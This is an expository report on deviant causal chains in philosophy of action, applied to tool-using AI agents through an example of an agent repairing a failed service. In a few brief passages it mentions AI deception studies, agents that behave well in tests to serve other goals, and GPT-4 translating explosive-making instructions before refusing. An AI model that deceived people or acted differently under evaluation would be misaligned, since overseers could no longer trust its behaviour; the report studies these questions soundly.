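# Varieties of deviant causal chains and their analogues in AI agents

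## What a deviant causal chain is and where it can go wrong

A deviant (or "wayward") causal chain is a sequence of events in which a person's intention causes the result they intended, but in a way that means they didn't bring it about intentionally. The topic belongs to the philosophy of action, which asks what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. A similar question arises for AI agents, systems in which a model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, because they can also reach a goal by a route they didn't plan.

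### The causal theory of action

Deviant causal chains matter to philosophers mostly because they make trouble for the causal theory of action, the view that a movement is an intentional action when the agent's reasons or intention cause it in the right way. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, traces the theory back to Aristotle. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave it its present form in papers published from 1963 onwards and collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

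Davidson took a reason to consist of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that a particular action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include wants, tastes, feelings of duty and anything else that inclines a person towards such actions. For example, a cook who adds sage to a stew might want to improve its taste and believe that sage will do so. The want and the belief rationalise the action, meaning that they show what the cook saw in adding sage. Davidson's more controversial claim was that they also cause the action.

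Davidson's argument is about the word "because" in explanations of action. The cook could want a tastier stew, believe that sage would help, and put sage in while thinking it was parsley. Or someone could bump his hand so that the sage falls in. In both cases he has the want and the belief, and the sage ends up in the pot, but the want and the belief are not why he added it. Davidson held that causation is missing, and he challenged philosophers who disagreed to say what else it could be. Many have accepted the argument, and a 2018 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy called the causal view of such explanations the dominant position.

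Davidson also held that one event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish for light is his reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the prowler. On Davidson's test of agency, an event is a person's action if it is intentional under at least one description. An officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck* in the belief that it is the *Tirpitz* does not sink the *Bismarck* intentionally. Sinking it is still his action, because it is the same event as his intentional attack on the ship in his sights. If you jiggle my hand and my coffee spills, the spill is not my action, because it is not intentional on my part under any description.

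The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency credits Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe with a "standard conception" on which intentional action is the more fundamental notion and action in general is explained in terms of it.

### Intention, plan and basic action

An intention is a state of being set on doing something. Davidson used the example of a person who intends to build a squirrel house but never picks up a hammer to show that intending is separate from acting. He had earlier thought that talk of the intention behind an action did not refer to any state of the agent, but he gave up that view. According to Paul, an intention represents a goal, tends to start the action, and guides the agent's behaviour until the action is complete. Someone who merely hopes or imagines that he will build a squirrel house may have the same squirrel house in mind, but hoping and imagining do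 not tend to make him start building it.

A plan is the agent's representation of the steps that lead to the goal. A person who wants light in a dark room plans to cross to the wall and press the switch, and expects the bulb to come on. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* treats plans as adding intentions about means to the intention about the end. Plans always leave out details. Nobody anticipates the exact path of their hand to the switch, and most people have no view about the wiring.

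A basic action is something an agent does without doing it by doing something else. For example, a person turns on a light by pressing the switch and presses the switch by moving a finger, so only moving the finger is basic. Davidson called such actions "primitive" and argued that they are all bodily movements, in a sense of "movement" broad enough to include standing still and doing sums.

Davidson accepted that a finger moves only because muscles contract, but he denied that contracting the muscles is therefore a more basic action than moving the finger. He said that contracting the muscles causes the finger to move, but does not cause *me to move my finger*, because contracting the muscles and moving my finger are the same action.

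Everything beyond the basic action depends on what happens in the world. Saying that a poisoner caused a death is short for saying that something the poisoner did, such as putting poison in a grapefruit, caused it. An agent's responsibility can therefore extend along a chain of effects, and that chain can go wrong at some point.

### Three conditions that are not enough

Suppose that the causal theory needed no more than a cause of the right content. Then these conditions would together guarantee that someone brought about a result intentionally:

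1. The agent intends the result.
2. The intention causes the result.
3. The result occurs.

An intention can cause the intended outcome without the agent bringing it about intentionally, as a case that Davidson made famous shows. A climber intends to loosen his hold on a rope to rid himself of the weight and danger of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves him, his grip fails, and the other man falls.

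In the other case, which Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a gunman shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death.

Both men got the result they intended, and got it because they intended it. Yet hardly anyone would say that the climber let go intentionally, or that the gunman intentionally killed his victim. *Action*, a 2005 book with a chapter called *Deviant causal chains and causal processes*, notes that causation by the agent's psychology may be necessary for intentional action without being sufficient.

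Paul's statement of the problem is slightly more demanding, because it requires what happens to conform to the agent's *representation* of what is to happen. The result depends largely on how much the representation contains. If it contains only the goal, the gunman meets the requirement. If it also contains the plan, he doesn't, because his plan involved no pigs, and the theory gives the right verdict. Including the plan does little to solve the climber's case. Keil quotes Ralf Stoecker's observation that the climber had no expectations about what would loosen his grip, and so no false ones. This is one reason to sort deviant chains by where they go wrong, since a solution for one kind may not work for another.

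Deviance differs from both failure and improvisation. Keil lists three things that can happen when something unforeseen interferes with an action. The agent may not get the result, or may notice the interference and adjust the plan so that the result still comes about. The chain is deviant only in the third case, where the result comes about without the agent having fitted the interference into the plan. If the gunman had seen the pigs and fired in order to drive them at his victim, he would have killed him intentionally.

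Deviant causal chains are physically ordinary. Keil compares the distinction between deviant and normal chains to the one between a medicine's effects and side effects. Ordinary body chemistry produces both, and we call something a side effect because nobody wanted it. A departure from the plan isn't enough to make a chain deviant, because hardly anything happens exactly as planned. Keil considers the suggestion that deviant chains depart from an assumption of normality implicit in the agent's plan, but he thinks this explains little until someone can say what "normal" means.

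Davidson proposed that a person acts with a certain intention if attitudes and beliefs that rationalise the action cause it "in the right way", but he called this account incomplete and unsatisfactory. In 1963 he had hoped to define the right way without circularity, and ten years later he despaired of doing so. He thought a full list of the conditions would amount to a law that whenever they held, an agent would perform an intentional action of a given type. He believed that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical, so he expected no such list, though he still thought that reasons cause actions.

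Others draw a harsher conclusion. George Wilson, quoted in Barry's *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation* (2009), saw in the problem a "global breakdown" of attempts to reduce explanation by purposes to explanation by causes. Barry answers that theories that explain actions by the agent's goals, without appealing to causes, face the same cases. The climber's goal does help explain why his grip failed, but in the wrong way. If Barry is right, deviant chains alone are no reason to abandon the causal theory, because competing theories also need an account of "the right way".

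Keil notes that causal theories of perception, knowledge and reference face the same problem as causal theories of action. For instance, a scene in front of someone might cause them to hallucinate that very scene, and they would still not be seeing it.

### The stages of a chain

The ordinary route to an intended result has four stages:

**reasons → intention → basic action → outcome**

A chain can go wrong at any of the three links between them.

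- **Between reasons and intention: antecedential deviance.** The agent's wants and beliefs produce an intention that fits them, but by some disturbance instead of through the agent's reasoning.
- **Between intention and basic action: basic deviance.** The intention produces a matching movement without the agent's control, as with the climber.
- **Between basic action and outcome: consequential deviance.** The agent moves as intended, and the movement then produces the outcome by a freak route, as with the gunman.

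Barry uses a pair of everyday cases to distinguish the last two. Robyn wants her cat off the windowsill and intends to wave her hand in its face. In the first version, she remembers how violently the cat lashes out, her hand starts to shake, and the cat jumps down when it sees the shaking. In the second, she waves as she intended, but before the cat notices, the wave brings down a badly installed ceiling fan, which frightens the cat off the sill. Her intention and the outcome are the same in both versions, but she controls her hand's movement only in the second.

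Davidson's test of agency distinguishes the two kinds. The gunman did not kill intentionally, but he did intentionally pull the trigger and shoot at his victim. The climber's loosening of his grip is not intentional under any description, so it is not an action. Keil points out that both kinds are therefore counterexamples to a causal account of doing some *particular* thing intentionally, such as killing a man, but only basic deviance is a counterexample to a causal account of acting intentionally at all.

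One more kind, heteromesial deviance, occurs when a second agent's action forms part of the causal chain. It can occur at more than one link in the chain. Suppose a man intends to switch on a lamp. If his arm does not respond and a scientist monitoring his brain works the muscles for him, the second agent comes between intention and basic action. If he presses the switch but the wire is dead, and a neighbour who saw him press it turns the lamp on from another socket, the second agent comes between basic action and outcome.

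A second agent can interfere even earlier in the chain. Barry describes a hypnotist, Evan, who makes Marti want to impress him and believe that buying hockey tickets is the way to do it. She forms the intention and buys the tickets. Evan interferes with her reasons, before she forms the intention, and Barry denies that she acts intentionally, although her own steps from there on look ordinary. Other people's actions do not always make a chain deviant. For example, a customer who orders coffee gets it through a waiter, as planned.

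### Rival names for the same distinctions

The terminology is confusing because philosophers named the kinds independently, and one word now has two meanings. The term "basic deviance" comes from John Bishop, whose *Natural Agency* (1989) defended the view that actions are behavioural events with the appropriate kind of mental causal history. Myles Brand's terms were in use a few years earlier, and Mele's *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains* (1987) adopted them and added another kind. Keil collects the four main pairs of terms.

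| Whose terms | Trouble before or in the basic action | Trouble after the basic action | Points to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | internal | external | Suggests a boundary at the agent's skin |
| Bishop | basic | non-basic | Boundary at the basic action |
| Mele | primary | secondary | Adds "tertiary" for chains that go astray before the agent forms the final intention |
| Brand | antecedential | consequential | "Antecedential" covers roughly what Bishop calls basic |
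| Usage here | basic | consequential | "Antecedential" is only for the link from reasons to intention |

Keil warns that the pairs are not fully equivalent. He cites Stoecker's case of a man with nausea who injects himself with a substance that does nothing. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. This case belongs with the pigs, because he carried out the injection as he intended and the trouble came afterwards, even though the chain goes astray inside his body and so sounds "internal". It is therefore better to draw the boundary where the basic action ends than at the surface of the body.

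Brand's term "antecedential" is the one most likely to cause confusion. Adams (1989), in *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed*, explains it as a wayward link between the intention and the bodily movement, as when a man intends to drop a precious vase and the intention makes him shake so that he drops it. In this report, that is basic deviance. Mele applies the term a little more widely, using an example that mentions no intention. A chemist wants to poison a colleague and believes he could do it by dropping cyanide into the colleague's tea. This desire and belief upset him so much that his hands shake and he spills some cyanide into the tea.

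Davidson's original climber is like the chemist. His belief and want unnerved him, and he never chose to let go. Keil points out that the story can easily be altered so that the climber loses control after forming the intention. The three-condition test above needs that altered version.

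## What counts as intention, action and outcome in an AI agent

The four stages describe a person with reasons, a body and a world to act on. To apply them to an AI agent, we have to decide which parts of the system correspond to the intention, the basic action and the outcome. The same fault can count as different kinds of deviance depending on where the basic action begins and ends.

### How a tool-using agent works

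Most current AI agents combine a language model with a program around it, which engineers call a harness. The model only produces text. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, carries out the requests in its output and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes much the same cycle for Claude:

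1. The harness puts together the context, which contains instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model produces output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. If the output contains a tool call, the harness reads it and runs it. A tool call names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a command for the computer to run.
4. The command changes something in the environment, such as a file, or just returns information.
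5. The harness adds the result to the context, and the cycle starts again from step 2. It ends when the model produces a message without a tool call.

Step 2 involves chance. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, separates the scoring of tokens from the choice of one. The tokens so far determine the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token. A selection rule then picks one. The rule can take the highest-scoring token, but often it samples, meaning that it picks at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. Sampling is also a source of luck, because it can produce an unlikely word even when the model gave another a much higher probability.

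The tokens so far determine the model's state, so information passes from one step to the next only through the context. Codex sends the whole conversation with each request and replaces it with a shorter version when it gets too long. If an agent writes down a plan, the plan can influence every later step while it stays in the context.

### The failed-service case

The rest of this report uses the following example. A web service stops working shortly after someone changes its configuration file, and an operator asks an AI agent to get it running again. The agent reads the service's log and finds that errors began right after the change. It then writes a two-step plan: undo the last configuration change, then restart the service so that it loads the old settings.

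The agent makes one call to restore the previous configuration file, another to restart the service, and a final one that requests a page to check that the service responds. In the normal case, the first call restores the file, the restart loads it, and the service works because of those two steps, as planned.

Codex has a tool for recording and updating plans, so a plan like this can be a separate entry in the context, not only part of the model's reasoning.

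### What could be the intention

The operator's request and the log messages take the place of the agent's reasons. The intention that follows from them could be the written plan, a goal represented inside the model, or a disposition that shows in the agent's behaviour.

The written plan fits one influential account of what intentions do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in treating intentions as commitments to courses of action, which keep an agent from reconsidering every option at every moment. A plan in the context can do this if it influences the agent's tool calls.

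There is some evidence that the reasoning a model writes before acting affects what it does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with a key and a locked door, reasoning in text before each move. They interrupted the reasoning and added one sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct. This always changed the model's preferred move to the suggested one when it had given its original choice a probability below 70%, and did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases.

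However, a model may state a choice after it has already made it. In over 99% of 753 decisions where the reasoning explicitly settled on a move, the model's preference had stabilised before the statement, typically about 500 tokens earlier. Shkolnikov warns that a reason the model gives afterwards may also be a rationalisation. A plan written before several tool calls is a better candidate for an intention than a remark made just before a single move, but Okcu and colleagues did not test such plans.

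The second candidate is inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the same model on similar grids using probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered sequences of planned moves and a rough map that included the goal's approximate location.

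Being able to read something out of a model doesn't show that it drives behaviour, though. Okcu and colleagues could predict how settled the model's choice was from the activity at one place in it. When they edited that activity to push the model towards a particular move, the edit worked 3.6% of the time, no better than a random edit of the same size. Replacing the entire stretch of activity with activity from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at best. They note that other edits might do better.

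The third candidate is behaviour, which researchers can study without access to the model's text or internals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still went to the end, which suggests that it had never been pursuing the coin. Behaviour can mislead too. Arghal and colleagues note that an agent might miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it, or behave well in a test to serve some other goal.

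The written plan is the best working choice for an agent's intention because it includes both the goal and the steps, which we can compare with what happened. Probes currently recover only rough versions of either. However, changing the plan should also change the agent's calls. Okcu and colleagues describe three moves in which a model chose a direction blocked by a wall, even though it correctly reported the wall when asked separately. If an agent's plan similarly fails to affect its calls, we shouldn't treat the plan as its intention.

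### What could be the basic action

In the failed-service case, the model emits text, the harness parses a tool call from it, and a computer runs a command. Any of these could be the basic action. Which one we choose determines how we classify a fault that occurs along the way but still causes the service to come back.

| Where the chain departs from the plan | Basic action is the emitted text | Basic action is the issued call | Basic action is the executed command |
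|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling puts a wrong word into the call | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| The harness misreads the text | Consequential | Basic | Basic |
| The computer runs a different command from the one in the call | Consequential | Consequential | Basic |
| The command runs correctly but has an unforeseen effect | Consequential | Consequential | Consequential |

The two middle rows change with the choice, although the fault itself stays the same.

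From here on, the basic action is the issued call, meaning the request as the harness reads it, with a tool name and arguments. Running the command isn't a basic action because the agent gets the command run *by* issuing a call. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model "never runs anything on its own".

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that language models have no strong distinction between action and communication, at least in ordinary conversation. If all emitted text counted as action, writing a plan would be as much a basic action as carrying it out, even though only a tool call makes the harness do something.

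Davidson's point about muscles suggests that emitting the text of a call and issuing the call are normally one action, like contracting the muscles and moving the finger. The text therefore need not be more basic than the call, even though the agent issues the call by emitting the text. The two are separate only if the harness parses the text incorrectly.

This choice treats the harness as part of the agent, at least until the harness has read the call. That matches engineering practice, since Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The column for emitted text is for readers who think the agent is the model alone.

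### Outcome, failure and deviance

Anthropic's guide defines the outcome of a test as the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a successful booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the failed-service case, the outcome is whether the service answers requests at the end, whatever the agent reports.

If the service is still down, the agent has failed. It may have picked the wrong remedy, or the restart may have crashed. The agent may even report success by mistake. None of these failures is a deviant causal chain, because such a chain has to reach the goal.

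An AI agent, like a person, can improvise without making the causal chain deviant. Suppose an agent's attempt to restart a service fails because the disk is full, so it reads the error, deletes some temporary files and tries again. The chain isn't deviant if the service then comes back in the way the agent's latest plan laid out, because the latest plan is the one that matters.

Other people's expectations don't affect whether a causal chain is deviant. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although Anthropic thought its solution was better for the user. The solution surprised the people who wrote the test, but the chain was not deviant because the agent found and used the loophole itself.

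### A formal definition of intent

Ward and colleagues define intention without relying on a written plan. They start from the idea that an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, but she would no longer want to if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

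The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, a diagram of variables joined by arrows showing causal influence. Some variables describe the world, one is the agent's decision, and others are utilities, numbers that measure how good the result is for the agent. Every variable except the decision is a function of the variables that influence it and of random background factors. A *setting* $e$ fixes all the background factors, and a *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for making the decision. A model used to judge intent has to represent the world as the agent believes it to be.

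An agent following $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables $O$ in setting $e$ if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables $Y$ that includes $O$, and for each variable in $Y$ a set of settings. The actual setting $e$ is in the sets for all the variables in $O$.
2. The agent could have followed some other policy $\hat\pi$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_\pi \mid W}\Big]$$

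3. No smaller set of variables or settings would satisfy this inequality.

The left side is the agent's expected utility under its own policy. The right side is its expected utility under the other policy if, in the chosen settings $W$, the variables in $Y$ still took the values they have under $\pi$. The third condition excludes side effects, which would otherwise be included with the outcomes that matter.

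In the failed-service case, suppose the agent gains 10 units of utility if the service runs and loses 1 for each of the two repair calls it makes. Suppose also that its model contains no randomness, so there is only one setting. In this model, the service runs only if the old configuration is back and the service has restarted.

| Policy | Expected utility | If the service were certain to run | If the old configuration were certain to be back |
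|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Restart only | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Undo the change, then restart | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The agent picks the last policy because it has the highest expected utility, 8. If the service were certain to run anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is more than 8, so the agent intends to get the service running. If the old configuration were certain to be back, restarting alone would be worth 9, so the agent intends to restore the configuration as a means of getting the service running. The restart also adds a line to the log. This is a side effect, because the other policies would still be worth only 0 and −1 if the line were guaranteed.

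If the service comes back by a route that isn't in the plan, the table stays the same, because every number in it comes from the agent's beliefs when it chose its policy. Under the definition, the agent therefore intended to get the service running in both the normal and the deviant variant.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recounts Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between an intention for the future, the intention *with which* someone acts, and intentional action. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action, and they want intent not to depend on success. Their phrase "intentionally causes" can mislead, because they prove only that the agent's decision causes the outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

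Ward and colleagues do discuss one classic deviant case. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They conclude that Louis did not kill his uncle intentionally, because he did not believe that the pedestrian was his uncle. This is the right answer, but the explanation doesn't depend on his nervousness. The same explanation wouldn't work for Davidson's climber, who knows who is hanging from the rope.

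For systems whose beliefs are hard to inspect, a behavioural version of the definition holds that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make it change its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent for an agent that would act optimally under any change to its environment and that departs from a baseline policy only for higher utility. They tested GPT-4 with the behavioural version. When asked about taking aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get help.

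Another test shows how hard the results can be to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In the failed-service case, a tester could tell the agent that the service is already running and see whether it drops the repair, but the added sentence might also affect the agent in other ways.

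### If AI agents have no intentions

Many people would reject attributing intentions to AI agents at all. *AI and World Models* (2026) holds that there are no beliefs inside a language model, and that people instinctively attribute mental states to anything that can hold a partly sensible conversation. To show how appearances can mislead, Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs it trades and does not admit it, which looks like deceit, but nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone.

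Others think that AI agents can have beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many philosophical accounts imply this for agents that store their beliefs and plans in ordinary language, but allows that the argument may fail on accounts that define belief by how human minds in particular work. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) appeals to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The paper argues that if this practice is useful, or even indispensable, its success is good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent.

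We can classify an agent's successes without settling this dispute. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", a category that can include belief-like and goal-like states in machines even if they aren't beliefs or desires in the traditional sense. On this approach, the plan in the failed-service case represents a goal and a route to it. We can check whether the plan influenced the calls, whether the service came back, and whether it came back by the planned route. A sceptic can accept the results of all these checks and still deny that the agent restores the service intentionally, even when everything goes to plan.

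*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests something similar, without claiming that the models are agents or have human-like minds. Jia gave two models descriptions of events and asked them to choose from six possible actions. When the models had only the piece of information that should decide the action, both chose correctly every time. When Jia swapped that piece for one from a different event, they were correct less than 2% of the time, and one of them followed the wrong information in about 96% of cases. The tests were easy, since the deciding information effectively contained the answer. But they show that an experimenter can find out what controls an agent's action by changing one part of the context at a time, and the same method would work on a written plan.

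## Basic deviance between intention and movement

In basic deviance, a person's intention causes the right movement without controlling it. Normally, the intention controls the person's next movement, much as part of an AI agent's context controls its next action. Changing one part of the context at a time shows which part controls the action.

### The climber before and after deciding

Davidson told the climber's story in *Freedom to Act* (1973) while discussing a proposal by the philosopher David Armstrong for dealing with the stampeding pigs. Armstrong proposed requiring the causal chain to follow, at least roughly, the pattern of the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, that the bullet would enter the victim's body, and that the victim would die, and the pigs broke that pattern. Davidson wasn't sure whether anyone could overcome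 the difficulty raised by the pigs, but a related one seemed to him "insurmountable". Armstrong's remedy assumes that wants and beliefs lead to the movement through reasoning, and they might not.

Davidson's original climber never chooses to let go. Wanting to be rid of the other man and believing that loosening his hold would achieve this is enough to unnerve him.

Adding a step to the theory does not solve the problem. If the want and the belief had to make the climber want to loosen his hold, and this second want had to cause the loosening, Davidson replied, we would have to ask both how the belief and the first want caused the second want and how the second want caused the loosening. Either could happen through the climber's nerves.

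An intention looks like a better addition, because the original climber hadn't decided to do anything. In Di Nucci's version (*Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, 2013), the climber decides to let go of the rope and so kill her companion, and this intention unnerves her so much that she loses her grip. The case is harder still if she intends to let go right now, because then nobody can object that her hand opened too early. Her intention has the right content and causes her hand to open at the right time, but she still doesn't let go intentionally. Adding the intention covers the step from wanting to deciding, but nerves can also interfere in the step from deciding to moving.

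Making the plan more detailed doesn't help much either. If the climber plans to open all her fingers at once, nervousness might make them open that way. People also rarely have such detailed plans for something as simple as opening a hand. We could include control in the plan, so that she intends both to let go and to have control over letting go. But Di Nucci argues that this gives up the simple causal theory, because it admits that an intentional action needs control as well as the right mental cause.

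### No action under any description

On the usual view, which follows from Davidson's test of agency, the climber performs no action when his hand opens, not even one with an unintended result. We could describe the event as opening his hand, letting go of the rope, dropping his partner or saving himself, but he does none of these things intentionally.

A plain reflex isn't an action either, but that is because no want or intention causes it. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what raising an arm involves beyond the arm's going up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* discusses his question and mentions a sleeping person whose arm rises because someone tickles them. A knee that jerks when a doctor taps it is similar. The causal theory correctly excludes these movements. The climber's hand opens just as involuntarily, but its causes include a want and a belief that fit the movement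 and, in the second version, an intention too. If the theory requires only a fitting mental cause, it wrongly counts the movement as an action. Criminal law separates acts from mere movements by requiring a voluntary act.

A reflex can also match an intention by coincidence. Suppose a patient intends to kick the doctor, but before he acts, the doctor's hammer makes his leg jerk and hit the doctor. The patient's intention didn't cause the kick, so this isn't a deviant causal chain.

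### Testing Bishop's definition

Bishop, quoted by Keil, defines basic deviance as deviance that "affects the causal link between mental states and basic action". This definition does not depend on whether the trouble happens inside or outside the body. In *Climbers, Pigs and Wiggled Ears*, Stoecker (2003) imagined a would-be doctor whose trouble began only after he had pushed in the needle, so his case, like the gunman's, is not one of basic deviance.

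It is harder to classify a fault that strikes when the basic action has begun but isn't over. Keil reports four ways in which, according to Mele, nerves might interfere with a climber who intends to let go now:

1. The intention never sends any signals to the muscles.
2. Signals set out but don't arrive. They unnerve the climber instead, and the intention soon disappears.
3. The intention survives, but nervousness temporarily takes away his control over his hands.
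4. The signals arrive and his fingers start to move. This unnerves him, and his grip loosens.

The first three fit Bishop's definition easily, since no basic action has started, but in the fourth, the climber has begun to let go intentionally. Mele answers that the rest of the movement isn't a "direct ballistic continuation" of what the climber started, so he doesn't perform the action of dropping his partner. This seems right, but it means that an intention has to do more than start a basic action.

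A nervous movement can also match the intention exactly. When Barry's Robyn frightens her cat with a shaking hand, someone could say that she didn't act intentionally because the shaking wasn't the wave she intended. But suppose that nerves open the climber's hand at the same moment, at the same speed and with the same finger movements as if he had let go on purpose. We then can't tell whether he acted by comparing the movement with the intention. Bishop's definition can still separate the two cases, because it concerns the link between intention and movement, but we need some way to examine that link.

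The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of solutions that distinguish intentional actions from deviantly caused movements by asking what would have happened if things had been slightly different. If the rope had been stickier, a climber letting go on purpose would have opened his hand differently, and if he had noticed that a safety latch held the rope to his hips, he would have done something else. The nervous climber's hand would have opened the same way in both cases.

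Harry Frankfurt illustrates his similar notion of guidance with a driver who lets his car coast downhill and never touches the controls because he is happy with its speed and direction. The car is still under the driver's guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. In the same way, a climber who lets go on purpose may guide his movement without ever correcting it, as long as he could.

Keil thinks these proposals give the causal theory less than it needs. The theory is meant to explain action by its causes, so its defenders can use words like "control" and "guidance" only if they can explain them without mentioning action. Bishop accepted that constraint. His solution requires, roughly, that if the intention had been different, the movement would have been different in a corresponding way. Keil objects that this goes beyond Davidson's theory, in which one event causes another however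 we describe them. That is a problem for anyone who wants to keep Davidson's theory unchanged, but it doesn't show that Bishop's solution gives wrong answers.

### Whether basic deviance is a special difficulty

Many philosophers think consequential deviance can be solved fairly simply by requiring the outcome to come about roughly as the agent planned. They think basic deviance is harder and needs its own solution.

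Markus Schlosser argued in 2007 that basic deviance is no harder to handle than the deviance in the pigs case, because the solution to that case already contains the solution to the climber case. His *Bending it Like Beckham* restates the idea. Both solutions depend on the content of the intention. An outcome beyond the basic action has to match that content, and the basic action itself has to happen *in virtue of* it. The climber's intention causes nervousness, which causes the hand to open, but the nervousness has no content about letting go of the rope. The content of the intention therefore doesn't explain why this type of movement occurred and not another.

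This requirement might seem to rule out every action, because nerve impulses and muscle contractions come between any intention and any movement, and they have no such content either. Myles Brand's solution, which allows nothing between the mental cause and the start of the bodily process, faces a similar problem. Keil objects that it excludes many clear cases of intentional action. Schlosser answers that impulses and contractions belong to a lower level of explanation. At the level of everyday psychology, which includes intentions, actions and nervousness, nothing comes between an ordinary intention and the action, but nervousness comes between the climber's intention and the movement.

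Torbjörn Tännsjö replied in 2009 that the trouble also appears in everyday psychology. When he kicks a ball, many movements of his legs "just happen". His wish to kick the ball causes them, but they aren't responses to its content. He accepted that something like Schlosser's proposal works for the climber, because the climber's control of his hands is crucial in that case. But he thought that each type of action has its own standard for the right kind of causal chain, so we can settle the climber's case without a general criterion. An ordinary kick, for example, doesn't require the control that a professional needs to curve the ball's flight.

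Schlosser found the first objection puzzling, since the leg movements are parts of the kick and a part of an action can't be its cause. His theory requires the kick as a whole to respond to the intention, but not every movement within the kick. He also denied that the curving shot needs a separate solution. On his view, the player's basic action is a certain kind of kicking movement, which has to happen in virtue of the intention's content. Whether the ball then curves is a question of whether the outcome matches the intention. He added that Tännsjö never says what the different standards for different actions are. This complaint is fair, because saying that the climber needs control of his hands identifies what is missing but doesn't explain how to recognise it.

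Di Nucci objects to an earlier step in Schlosser's solution, the assumption that nervousness can't pass on the influence of an intention's content. Schlosser treats this as trivial, but Di Nucci sees no reason to grant it. The objection has some force. The thought of killing a man presumably unnerved the climber, and he would have stayed calm if he had intended to tie his shoelace, so the content of his intention did make a difference.

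The content of the climber's intention explains why he became nervous, but it doesn't explain why his nerves produced the movement he intended and not some other movement. If he had been planning to push his companion off a ledge with his boot, the same horror could have opened the same hand. If we read Schlosser's condition as requiring the content to explain why the intended movement occurred, it survives the objection, though it then looks very much like Bishop's.

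### Armstrong's computer

In another answer, Armstrong compared the climber to a faulty computer. A computer might produce the correct output because of a "disorganization" of its internal processes rather than by computing it in the standard way. Armstrong argued that people also contain mechanisms that can malfunction. Philosophers could then leave it to scientists to say exactly how the normal mechanism works.

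Keil replies that nothing in the climber need have malfunctioned. His reasoning worked properly through to its conclusion. Nervousness is an ordinary response to a terrible thought, and it ordinarily loosens a person's grip. A physiologist would have no reason to single out this process unless a philosopher had already said that the result wasn't intentional.

Mele suggested looking for the fault later in the causal chain, in the control of the muscles. He imagined agents whose muscle control shuts down whenever anything interferes with the normal guidance of a movement. A climber like this wouldn't drop his partner if his nerves interfered. Mele left open whether human beings are like this. Keil accepts that the approach might work for basic deviance if he is wrong about the physiology, but says it can't work for the case of the pigs, because the gunman's reasoning, nerves and muscles all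 worked as they should. Keil therefore considers consequential deviance the harder problem, contrary to the common view.

### A quoted command that runs

In the failed-service case, suppose that the agent's first call has restored the old configuration file. The agent then considers whether to restart the service immediately or ask the operator first, and it writes out both options, quoting the exact restart command under the first. The harness, which searches the model's output for anything formatted as a tool call, treats the quoted command as a real call and runs it. The service loads the old settings and works again.

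This resembles Davidson's original climber, because the agent has reasons to restart the service but hasn't decided to do it now. In an analogue of the second version, the agent decides to restart the service and, while explaining its decision, quotes the command it is about to issue. The harness runs the quoted command before the agent makes the call.

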